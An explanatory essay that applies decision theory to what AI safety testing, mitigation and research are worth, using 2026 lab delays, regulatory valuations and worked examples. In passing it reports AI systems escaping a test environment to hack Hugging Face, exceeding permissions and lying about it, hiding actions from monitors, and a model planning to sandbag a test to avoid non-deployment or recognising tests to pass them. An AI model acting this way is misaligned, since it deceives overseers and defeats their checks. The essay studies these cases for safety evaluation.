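# Asking AI decision-makers what safety research is worth, and getting consistent answers

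## What it means to value safety research

Valuing AI safety research means deciding how much money, computing power and staff time to spend, and how much delay to accept, to learn whether an AI system is dangerous, to make it less dangerous, or to get better at both. People who run AI companies face this question when they release a model, regulators when they write rules, and charitable funders whenever they make a grant. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, defines this value exactly. Economists and psychologists have developed ways to ask people for such values, and have found that the answers often change with the wording of the question.

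Suppose an executive at an AI lab has a finished model and a release date, and the safety team asks for three more weeks to test whether the model could help an attacker break into hospital networks. Each week of delay would cost the company $10 million, and the executive puts the chance of a serious attack at 2% and the damage at $5 billion. These figures are invented, and a real executive would have trouble naming any of them, but the choice is realistic enough. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns its own researchers had raised. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and explained that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior.

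### Who decides, and what each one pays

Lab executives, regulators and grantmakers all make decisions of this kind. They pay in different currencies, and they count different people's losses.

For safety, a lab executive gives up revenue, computing power that could have trained or run other models, staff and time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, moved dozens of technical staff to security, monitoring, safeguards and alignment (making a model act on its users' intentions and on human values), and was moving more than 100 others out of the teams that build its models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) relays a list from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of nine decisions that involved sacrifices. In one, Anthropic kept the Mythos-class models, which it had in February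 2026, from general release until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were in place. Amodei said this lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". An executive who makes a bad release risks, first, harm to the company itself: lawsuits, departing customers and a ruined reputation. Harm to strangers affects the decision only as far as the executive cares about it or the law makes the company pay for it.

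A regulator spends public money on inspectors and testing staff, and it meets political opposition from people who wanted the product and people who hoped to sell it. Firms and their customers bear most of the expense of a rule, and officials usually have to count that as well. Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. There is disagreement about whose costs and benefits should count. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for comparing policy options, defines social value as value to UK residents, including risks to their wellbeing. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the guidance that the White House budget office issued in 2023 took a global view in some cases, but *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of the draft, recommended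 limiting the primary analysis to US citizens and residents. For an AI model used worldwide, that choice could change the answer severalfold.

Officials also decide how much weight to give future losses. HM Treasury discounts most costs and benefits at 3.5% a year for the first thirty years, but effects on life and health at 1.5%. At these rates, a life lost thirty years from now counts about 64% as much as one lost today, while an ordinary cost counts about 36% as much.

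A grantmaker pays out of a limited fund, so each grant for safety work displaces another grant. The losses that count are those the fund exists to prevent, which may include losses to foreigners and people not yet born.

Removing the danger altogether would spare the world an expected loss of $100 million (2% of $5 billion), which equals the cost of ten weeks of delay at $10 million a week. Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the damage. An executive who counts only the company's losses should then wait at most one week. A regulator who counts everyone's losses should accept up to ten weeks, if a week of delay costs the public about as much as it costs the company. A three-week delay is therefore too long for the executive but well within the regulator's limit, even though they agree on every fact about the model.

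### What testing, mitigation and research change

The phrase "safety work" covers activities that enter a decision at different points. Safety testing reveals whether a given system is dangerous and leaves the system as it was. What changes is the executive's belief. Say the three weeks of tests have a one-in-ten chance of raising an alarm. After an alarm the executive would put the chance of an attack at 11%, and after a clean result at 1%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each result is, comes to

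$$0.1 \times 11\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 2\%,$$

which is where the executive started. On average the test has made the release no safer. It helps only if the executive would do something different after an alarm, such as holding the model back, and what it is worth for that reason goes by the name of value of information: how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing.

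Mitigation lowers the chance or the size of the harm, even if nobody learns anything. A filter that cuts the chance of an attack from 2% to 1% saves an expected $50 million if the executive counts all the damage. In its manual, HM Treasury defines risk mitigation in nearly the same words and tells officials to weigh the cost of prevention against the savings when things go wrong. The manual lists research, evaluations of earlier programs and pilot studies under a separate heading, as ways to reduce uncertainty.

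Safety research, as the term is used here, produces better tests, new mitigations or the knowledge both depend on. It usually does nothing for the release an executive is currently deciding on, but it provides better options next year, such as a test that misses less or a filter that takes one week to build instead of three. Other companies may gain these options too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives this as one of the reasons for founding Anthropic, since competitors can adopt technical safety methods once they are published. A lab that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to value research below what it is worth to everyone, so a grantmaker has a reason to pay for it that the lab lacks.

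Real decisions often mix safety testing with mitigation, which makes them easy to misread. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the main purpose is to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That is mostly mitigation, so the six weeks should not be taken as the delay Anthropic would accept for safety testing.

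### Stated and revealed value

A *stated value* is what a person says something is worth in answer to a question, as when the executive tells an interviewer that the tests would be worth four weeks. A statement that safety is a top priority doesn't qualify, because it gives no amount. Economists use surveys to collect stated values for goods that have no market. The OECD describes the most direct method, contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people what they would pay for a hypothetical change, or what compensation they would accept, and says the method's validity is still the central debate. Ofwat (2023), the water regulator for England and Wales, sees the hypothetical scenario as both a strength and a weakness, because researchers can value changes that have not happened yet but respondents never have to pay. Governments have still relied on the answers. The UK government's *Economic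 valuation with stated preference techniques* points to a long history in health and safety, where studies of what people would pay for a change in their risk of illness, injury or death have informed policy. Those respondents were valuing changes in their own risks, which is a different task from valuing a test of somebody else's software.

A *revealed value* is what a person's actual choices imply. An executive who accepts three weeks of tests at a cost of $10 million a week reveals that the tests are worth at least $30 million to the company, and one who refuses reveals that they are worth less. A single choice gives only a bound, so finding a more exact value would require watching the same executive choose at several prices.

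Even the bound is hard to estimate from a real case. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the six weeks "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That suggests a large sacrifice, but the same report says Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, and the essay covered much besides the delay, so the rise doesn't prove that waiting was free. It does make the cost to the company's owners very uncertain. Accounts also differ on what the company gave up. Amodei's own passage describes a delay of training, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says the company is also pausing the general release of new advanced models. An outsider can say that Anthropic's leaders valued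 the combined gains in security, alignment and perhaps goodwill more than what they thought they were giving up. It would be hard to conclude much more without knowing how large that sacrifice was or how much they valued each gain.

### Prices, gambles and descriptions

*Willingness to pay* is the most a person would give up to get a benefit. The executive, for example, would wait up to three weeks to have the tests. *Willingness to accept* is the least a person would take to go without the benefit. Once the tests are scheduled, the same executive would cancel them only to save five weeks or more. In experiments, people commonly ask more to part with a thing than they would have paid to get it, so asking about cutting a safety program may produce a higher value than asking about starting it.

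*Expected utility* is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i u_i.$$

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the person choosing. Suppose the executive counts all the damage and measures utility in millions of dollars, with zero for a harmless release today. Releasing now has an expected utility of 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × (−5,000) = −100. Spending three weeks on the filter that halves the risk has an expected utility of 0.99 × (−30) + 0.01 × (−5,030) = −80, so the executive should wait. The two options would be equally good if the filter took five weeks, a delay that costs $50 million, so the executive's willingness to pay for the filter is $50 million.

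A *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount a person finds exactly as good as a given gamble. If the executive would pay an insurer up to $150 million to take over the whole risk of releasing now, the certainty equivalent of that release is a loss of $150 million, although the expected loss is only $100 million. Expected utility theory allows for such caution, because each additional dollar lost may reduce utility by more than the one before.

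A *framing effect* occurs when people answer differently because the same options are described differently. For example, an executive might buy a test because it catches nine dangerous models in ten, but turn it down if told that it misses one in ten. The best-known cases come from medicine. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) describes a 1982 experiment in which McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of 100 surgery patients, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. With radiation, the figures are 100, 77 and 22. When people were given these numbers of survivors, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% when they were given the corresponding numbers of deaths.

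### Coherent answers

A set of answers is *coherent* if one set of probabilities and one utility function can produce all of them. Every option the person prefers must have the higher expected utility, and every price they state must be the one at which paying and going without are equally good. Blume and colleagues prove a theorem of the kind that supports this definition, showing that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, then probabilities and utilities exist that reproduce them. Their version takes into account how the person understands the problem, so someone who doesn't see that 90 survivors in 100 means 10 deaths can prefer different treatments under the two descriptions without violating the axioms.

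Incoherence is easiest to see with ratios. Suppose a grantmaker is considering three projects: A, a test for deceptive models; B, a filter for dangerous requests; and C, a database of past accidents. Write V for the gain in expected utility from funding a project, compared with funding nothing. The grantmaker says that A is worth twice B, that B is worth three times C, and that A is worth twice C. The first two answers give

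$$V(A) = 2V(B) = 2 \times 3V(C) = 6V(C),$$

and the last gives V(A) = 2V(C). If C is worth anything at all, no utility function yields both. Any two of the answers can stand together, so something has to go, and it matters what. Raising the last ratio to six keeps A on top. Keeping the last two answers makes A worth two thirds of B, which puts the filter ahead of the test.

Coherent answers can still be wrong, because coherence only requires them to be consistent with each other. An executive who puts the chance of the hospital attack at one in a billion will value its complete prevention at $5, and can answer every question consistently with that value even though the probability is wrong. Philosophers and economists disagree about how binding even this limited standard is.

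Consistency matters here because the way a question is asked can decide whether a project is funded. Suppose the grantmaker would pay $1 million for C, and A costs $4 million. If a colleague asks the grantmaker to compare A with B and then B with C, the answers imply that A is worth $6 million, so the project goes ahead. If the colleague asks about A and C directly, A is worth only $2 million, and the project is rejected. The people who word such questions inside a lab often want a particular answer, and they can choose among many true descriptions. For a company with a three-month lead, for example, a six-week delay can also be described as a loss of nearly half its lead.

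## How labs and regulators value safety work in practice

Labs show how much they value safety work through the costs and delays they accept. Regulators show it through the monetary values they assign to risks to life, the research they fund and the evidence they want before they act. Studying these choices avoids the problem that wording can sway what people say about the value of safety work, but the resulting inferences are fragile, mostly because it is hard to tell what the money bought.

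### What a delay buys besides a test

The executive in the hospital example would give up $30 million by accepting three weeks of tests, which seems to put their value at $30 million or more. But suppose, again with invented figures, that the company's engineers use those weeks to fix a flaw that would have let thieves copy the model, and that the executive thinks the fix is worth $10 million. The company is fighting a lawsuit, and its lawyers expect a record of careful testing to save $8 million. A reputation for caution should bring in another $6 million from business customers. The tests themselves then only have to be worth the remainder, in millions of dollars:

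$$V(\text{tests}) \ge 30 - (10 + 8 + 6) = 6.$$

So a sacrifice of $30 million shows only that the tests are worth at least $6 million to the executive. If the lawyers had expected to save $14 million, that minimum would be zero, and the executive might have run the tests even while believing they were useless.

Refusals are no easier to interpret. Suppose the executive believes that a delay would let a careless competitor take the lead, and would pay $40 million to prevent that. The delay then costs $70 million in total, and refusing it shows only that the executive values the tests at less than $46 million. An outsider who knew only about the revenue would have put the limit at $30 million.

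If a company has published a policy that requires tests at a certain level of danger, an executive may run them just to avoid breaking the policy in public. In that case, the decision mostly reflects how much the people who wrote the policy valued the tests, perhaps years earlier and without knowing what the delay would cost.

### What OpenAI gave up in 2026

All of these complications were present when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, slowed its own work in August 2026. In July, its AI agents had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the company's responses to this incident and to early signs that its next model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever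 they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually let the work resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the models it planned to release next. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer, until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays", but did not give a figure. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports an outside estimate that the computing power used to investigate the hack cost between $4 million and $15 million. The estimate leaves out the paused training runs, which may well have cost more.

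OpenAI did publish one figure that compares safety work with other uses of computing power. Its new monitoring system, in which AI models watch other models for unauthorized behavior, uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference (the running of trained models) that it watches. OpenAI uses this computing power every day, even after public attention fades, so it is better evidence of a lasting value than a two-week pause during a scandal. But The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the system as covering the riskiest work, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't include that work's share of its total computing power. If the share were a quarter, the monitoring would add 5% to the total.

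On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety policy first published in 2023, then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company also told the White House about its plans. Better security protected OpenAI too, since agents that can break into Hugging Face can presumably damage OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the hack, but the prospect of a second one probably played some part.

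The benefit of the delay is about as uncertain as its cost. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, ran without the usual safeguards and 56% of the time tried to get into off-limits systems instead of solving its task. Astra never did. But these figures compare two different models, and measuring the delay's effect would require results for Astra from before and after it. OpenAI also credits Astra's better behavior to several long-running lines of work.

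OpenAI probably made a clearer sacrifice when it limited who could use Astra for cybersecurity. Only a handful of partners were to get its most advanced features at first, even though OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI planned to widen access later, so it was mostly postponing sales.

Another pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and to fix the flaws they found, then resumed training its most capable models on October 1.

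The same article covers a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI. The reviewers found several weaknesses, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Letting outsiders look for flaws and publish them may damage a company's reputation, whereas in the earlier example reputation was one of the gains.

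OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September after tests in which the model exceeded its permissions and was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It is hard to say how much OpenAI gave up. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that the company planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, so it lost a release date but kept most of its investment. OpenAI had other reasons to wait, because Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week, though Anthropic's release of a rival model the same day added pressure not to. Part of the decision may also have been ordinary quality control,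 since customers dislike software that misreports its own work.

OpenAI's choices are more useful as a check on its promises. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it then had to a new team, Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Within a year the team no longer existed, and half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that it never got the promised computing power. If the sources are right, the revealed value of that research was well below the stated value. The 20% that OpenAI now devotes to monitoring is a share of something smaller, so it doesn't fulfil the 2023 promise. An essay on OpenAI's website also contains a pledge to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but the pledge specifies no amount, so hardly any choice could contradict it.

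Anthropic's numbers have similar gaps. The company was moving more than 100 people out of the teams that build its models, but nobody can convert that into a share of its effort without knowing how many people stayed and how long the others would be gone. The value that its choices suggest it places on safety work also seems to have changed quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web, and in November it delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. Its leaders may have come to think that the danger was greater or that a delay would hurt the company less, but their choices alone don't show which.

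### A developer with a safety budget

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* is about how to make AI companies safer, but it also helps explain when outsiders can infer from a developer's behavior how much usefulness it would give up for a given gain in safety. Usefulness is whatever the developer wants from its AI, measured for example by how fast its work progresses, and safety is a lower chance of catastrophe. In the model, the developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness, called its safety budget, and it uses that budget on the measures that reduce risk the most for the usefulness lost.

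Suppose a developer can choose among three safety measures, with invented numbers. A filter takes two days and lowers the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. Better isolation of test systems takes five days and lowers it by one point, and an outside audit takes ten days and lowers it by half a point. Per percentage point, the filter takes four days, isolation five and the audit twenty. If the developer will accept seven days of delay in total, it should use the filter and isolation and skip the audit. An observer can then conclude that it values a one-point reduction in risk at somewhere between five and twenty days of delay. To get more safety from this developer, someone has to invent measures that take less time per point or persuade it to accept a longer delay.

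Redwood Research describes two situations in which a developer might behave like this. In the first, the developer agrees with the observer about everything but is in a hurry, because a competitor is a year behind and letting it catch up would be disastrous. If extra progress is worth less the more the developer already has, getting better at building AI lets it put more into safety. In the second, the developer might care much less about the risk than the observer does, but have valuable employees who do care and could quit. Management then agrees to changes up to some total burden on the company, and the employees pick the ones that reduce risk the most.

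The model fails when a company is under pressure from people with different ideas of what is safe. Staff may be angry about something they haven't thought through. Outside assessors need arguments their audience will accept, and a law has to specify in advance measures that inspectors can check. A company under this kind of pressure tries to satisfy its critics. It might run the ten-day audit, which everyone can see, and skip the isolation. Skipping the isolation implies that a point of risk is worth less than five days, but running the audit implies at least twenty, so no single value fits both choices.

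Redwood Research considers these cases plausibly more important than the ones the model fits. OpenAI in September 2026, facing a lawsuit, a Senate hearing and a scandal, resembles them much more than it resembles a company quietly spending a budget. A law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover at some percentage would bring back efficient trade-offs, since each company would look for the cheapest way to get under the cap. The post's author considers such a law very unlikely. He or she expects companies to run takeover risks of 10% or 20% a year, and thinks governments that believed this would do something much more drastic than set a cap.

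### The price of a life, applied to AI

Regulators do put an explicit price on one kind of risk, the risk of death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. That amount is called the *value of a statistical life*. It describes what people pay for small changes in their own risk, and hardly anyone would accept it in exchange for certain death.

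*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this price to AI. US agencies use values of about $10 million or more per life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. The sum can be that large because it buys decades of life and people could pay it over many years. Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate if the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years.

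Jones motivates the exercise with Covid-19, when the US gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. It is also hard to calculate how much the US paid per life saved, because the 0.3% covers people who died despite the lost output, and neither figure shows how many deaths were prevented.

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do. Jones therefore multiplies by the effectiveness of the spending:

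$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v.$$

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, and *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, *v* is about 180 ($10 million divided by $56,000). The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. With that elasticity and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend just under 1.8% of income.

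His full model assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The model counts no benefit to future generations, and it puts no value on a delay because it assumes that someone will build the AI. On these assumptions, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or the spending did too little.

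The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of a life it starts from. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000, while lowering risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth 0.33% × $10 million, or $33,000. The mismatch seems to come from the units. The March 2025 version of the paper measures spending against ten years of income but the value of life against one year of consumption, which makes the spending look ten times cheaper. With matching units, the first dollars spent reduce risk at a rate worth about $35,000 for every $85,000, or 41 cents on the dollar, so the best policy is to spend nothing. If the risk were 5%, the median answer to one question in a large survey of AI researchers, the first dollar would return about $2.

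The short formula needs the same correction. Its 1.8% is right for a single year of spending, but spread over ten years it is about 0.18% a year. For the United States that would still be around $50 billion a year, whereas optimal spending in the corrected full model is zero for the same 1% risk. The results differ because the short formula uses a constant elasticity, which makes the first dollars extremely effective, while in the full model they are barely more effective than later ones. Jones picks both assumptions by judgment, and a regulator would have to know which is closer to the truth before using either number.

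### What funders spend

Actual budgets for safety research are far smaller than $50 billion. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, has £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI counts it among the largest dedicated funding efforts for independent alignment research. The fund chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications in its first round, and it offers grants of up to £1 million, or more in some cases. Governments, companies and charities all contribute, so public money makes up only part of the £27 million.

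At $1.30 to the pound, £27 million is about $35 million, or three and a half statistical lives at $10 million each. Counting only the roughly 340 million people in the United States, the fund would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about one in 100 million. The funders may expect a larger reduction, because a contribution gives only a lower bound on what the research is worth to whoever pays. The size of a budget may depend on ministers, a shortage of good proposals or the hope that somebody else will pay. Rejected applications don't give an upper bound, since a fund that can afford 60 projects has to turn down the sixty-first even if that project is worth far more than it costs.

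OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total (about $7 million), which is within the range outsiders estimated for the cost of the computing power used to investigate the July hack. The amount is a poor measure of how much OpenAI values alignment research, because the gift also earns goodwill and because the company does research of its own that depends on its most advanced models and a lot of computing power.

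### How much evidence to demand before regulating

The amount of evidence regulators demand before they act also implies a value for research. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion accident if a certain kind of AI system is dangerous, which officials think is 10% likely. The rule would save an expected $5 billion, and it would be worth having at any probability above 2%. An agency that insists on a probability of at least 50% will wait instead, and bear the expected loss of $5 billion. If a study could settle the question in time, this agency would pay for the rule only if the danger were real, at an expected cost of 10% × $1 billion = $100 million. The study is therefore worth up to $4.9 billion to it. For an agency prepared to act right away, the study would only save the cost of a needless rule, so it would be worth $900 million.

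So an agency that demands more evidence should also be willing to pay more for research. The agency could reply that the accident would cost only $2 billion, which would make 50% the correct threshold. The study would still be worth $100 million, nearly three times the Alignment Project's total funding.

Politicians and researchers have argued about how much evidence AI policy should require, in a debate over "evidence-based AI policy". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples from people who want a high standard. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, he argued that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt highly committal policies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan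 and Sayash Kapoor go further and consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence when there is no past data to check the estimate against. If they are right, no agency can say whether the probability is above or below 2%, and Jones has no risk estimate to put into his formula.

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that the existing evidence is biased, so waiting for it means overlooking certain risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to study than others. A good record can mislead people, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth launch. And tobacco and fossil fuel companies have called for more research to delay regulation.

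They propose treating rules about what developers may do with AI differently from rules about how they go about it. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban on some use of AI, but is a reason to hurry with requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents, because those requirements produce the evidence. Of the 15 such measures they list, they counted nine fully in place in the European Union in February 2025, and one each in the United Kingdom and the United States.

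The disagreement is fairly narrow, since Bommasani and co-authors also call for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting. They are criticized for not saying what regulators should do to bring these about. The burden of the 15 measures is a more serious dispute. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, and expect the other measures to be far lighter than bans, partly because large developers have already promised to do much of what they require. This is convincing for registration, but outside risk assessments take skilled people and time, and OpenAI's 20% suggests that close monitoring can take a good deal more resources than paperwork.

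Some critics also fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. They could have added that information collected to guide policy is worth collecting only if it might change a policy, in either direction.

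## What a safety test or a research result is worth

A safety test, too, has value only if it might change a decision, and decision theory turns this into a calculation. Suppose that releasing a model pays +100 if it is sound and −400 if it has a dangerous flaw. Withholding it pays 0 either way, and the executive puts the chance of a flaw at 10%. The figures are invented and could stand for millions of dollars. Assume for now that the executive cares only about the average payoff. Releasing is then worth

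$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 400 = 50,$$

so an executive who can't learn anything more should release.

### Perfect and imperfect information

An infallible test would find the model sound nine times in ten, and the executive would release it for +100. The tenth time, the executive would withhold it and get 0. That averages 90, so the infallible test is worth 90 − 50 = 40. In general, write P(s) for the probability of each state of the world *s* (here, sound or flawed) and u(a, s) for the payoff of action *a* in that state. The value of perfect information is

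$$V_{\text{perfect}} = \sum_s P(s)\max_a u(a,s) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

The executive picks the best action for each state in the first term, but must use a single action for all states in the second. No test of the same question can be worth more than the difference between the two terms. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) uses this difference as an upper bound when a company decides whether to fund a trial of an AI system, and then estimates what the company could learn from that particular trial.

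Real tests make mistakes. Suppose this one catches 85% of flawed models and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models like the executive's, the results would be:

| Result | Sound models | Flawed models | Chance of a flaw given this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 85 | 49% |
| Clean | 810 | 15 | 1.8% |

Releasing is better than withholding if the chance of a flaw is below 20%, the break-even point at which 0.8 × 100 = 0.2 × 400. The executive should therefore withhold after an alarm and release after a clean result, which yields 0.81 × 100 − 0.015 × 400 = 75 on average. The average without the test is 50, so the test is worth 75 − 50 = 25. Catching flaws saves 0.085 × 400 = 34, and false alarms lose 0.09 × 100 = 9 by blocking safe releases.

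With *k* for the result of the test, the general formula is

$$V_{\text{test}} = \sum_k P(k)\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid k)\,u(a,s) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use this formula to value explanations of why an AI model gave a certain output. They point out that the formula assumes an ideal user, so it gives an upper limit on what real people gain from the same information. But an explanation computed entirely from data the user already has is worth nothing to an ideal user, while it may help a real one who would have missed something. So far the evidence for such help is weak. They cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

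### How the value depends on the prior

The value of a test depends heavily on the prior, which is the chance of a flaw before testing. The table compares the infallible test, the real test and a mitigation that halves the chance of a flaw.

| Chance of a flaw | Best payoff without any of them | Infallible test is worth | Real test is worth | Mitigation is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
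| 10% | 50 | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| 20% | 0 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| 40% | 0 | 60 | 30 | 0 |

When the prior chance of a flaw is 1%, an alarm raises it only to about 8%, because almost all alarms are false. That is still below 20%, so the executive would release anyway and the test is worth nothing, though people do sometimes pay for information they can't use. The real test starts to have value at a prior of about 3% and is worth most at 20%, where the executive is equally inclined to release or withhold. Above 60% it is worth nothing, because the executive would withhold even after a clean result.

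An executive who believes the chance is 1% when the evidence supports 10% will therefore turn down a test worth 25, and will feel consistent in doing so. The people most confident in a model see the least reason to test it.

The mitigation is also worth 25 at a prior of 10%, since it raises the payoff of releasing to 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 75. This tie depends on the prior. At 1% a coherent executive prefers the mitigation, and at 20% the test, so a lab can't use one fixed number for how many tests a filter is worth.

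It also can't add the two values up. At 10%, the mitigation lowers the chance of a flaw to 5%, and a test that is just as accurate on the improved model then adds only 7.5. Together they are worth 32.5, well below the 50 you get by adding their separate values. At 40%, they are worth more together than the sum. The mitigation alone is worth nothing, because it only gets the model to the point where releasing and withholding are equally good, but the pair is worth 60, twice as much as the test alone. Someone who asks an executive to value each safety measure separately and then sums the answers may set the budget much too high or too low, even if every answer is correct.

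### Equal averages, unequal risks

At a prior of 10%, the test and the mitigation have the same average payoff but different risks. With the test, the executive has an 81% chance of gaining 100, a 17.5% chance of gaining nothing, and a 1.5% chance of losing 400. With the mitigation, the executive has a 95% chance of gaining 100 and a 5% chance of losing 400. An executive whose company might not survive a loss of 400 has a good reason to pay more for the test.

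Expected utility theory allows for this caution. Suppose payoffs of +100, 0 and −400 have utilities of 100, 0 and −600. Releasing right away then has an expected utility of 90 − 60 = 30, compared with 81 − 9 = 72 with the test and 95 − 30 = 65 with the mitigation. The test adds 42 and the mitigation 35, although their expected payoffs are equal, so unequal answers here don't prove that a decision-maker is incoherent.

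The executive's other answers might not fit these utilities, which make releasing worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is below one in seven, instead of one in five. Suppose the executive prefers the test to the mitigation but would also release a model with a 25% chance of a flaw. The second answer implies that the loss counts for less than 300, and at that level the mitigation is better. No single utility function fits both answers. An interviewer could discover this by asking for the probabilities and the utilities separately.

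### How far to trust the test

The 85% is itself an estimate. Suppose the testers got it by planting flaws in other models and counting how many the test found. The figure applies to a new model only if its flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones were.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that believes there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant did so 1% of the time, in tests as in real use, 1,000 clean tests would reduce that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant recognised every test and behaved well in all of them, it would be as likely as an aligned one to produce a clean record, and the chance would stay at 50%. Models have had some ability to recognise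 tests for a while. Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in 2025, once planned to give wrong answers in a biology test because a high score would have prevented its deployment, then wrote that this looked like a test of its honesty and answered correctly.

Suppose a flawed model in the release example has a 30% chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout. The catch rate drops to 0.7 × 85% = 59.5%, and the value of the test drops from 25 to 14.8. If the chance of recognition is above about 74%, the test is worthless. Repeating the test doesn't fix this, because the models that recognise it pass every time. Even if repetition caught every other flawed model and never failed a sound one, a model that passed every run would still have a 3.2% chance of being flawed. The danger may be greater than these figures suggest, since a model that can recognise a test may also do more damage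 than the average flawed model.

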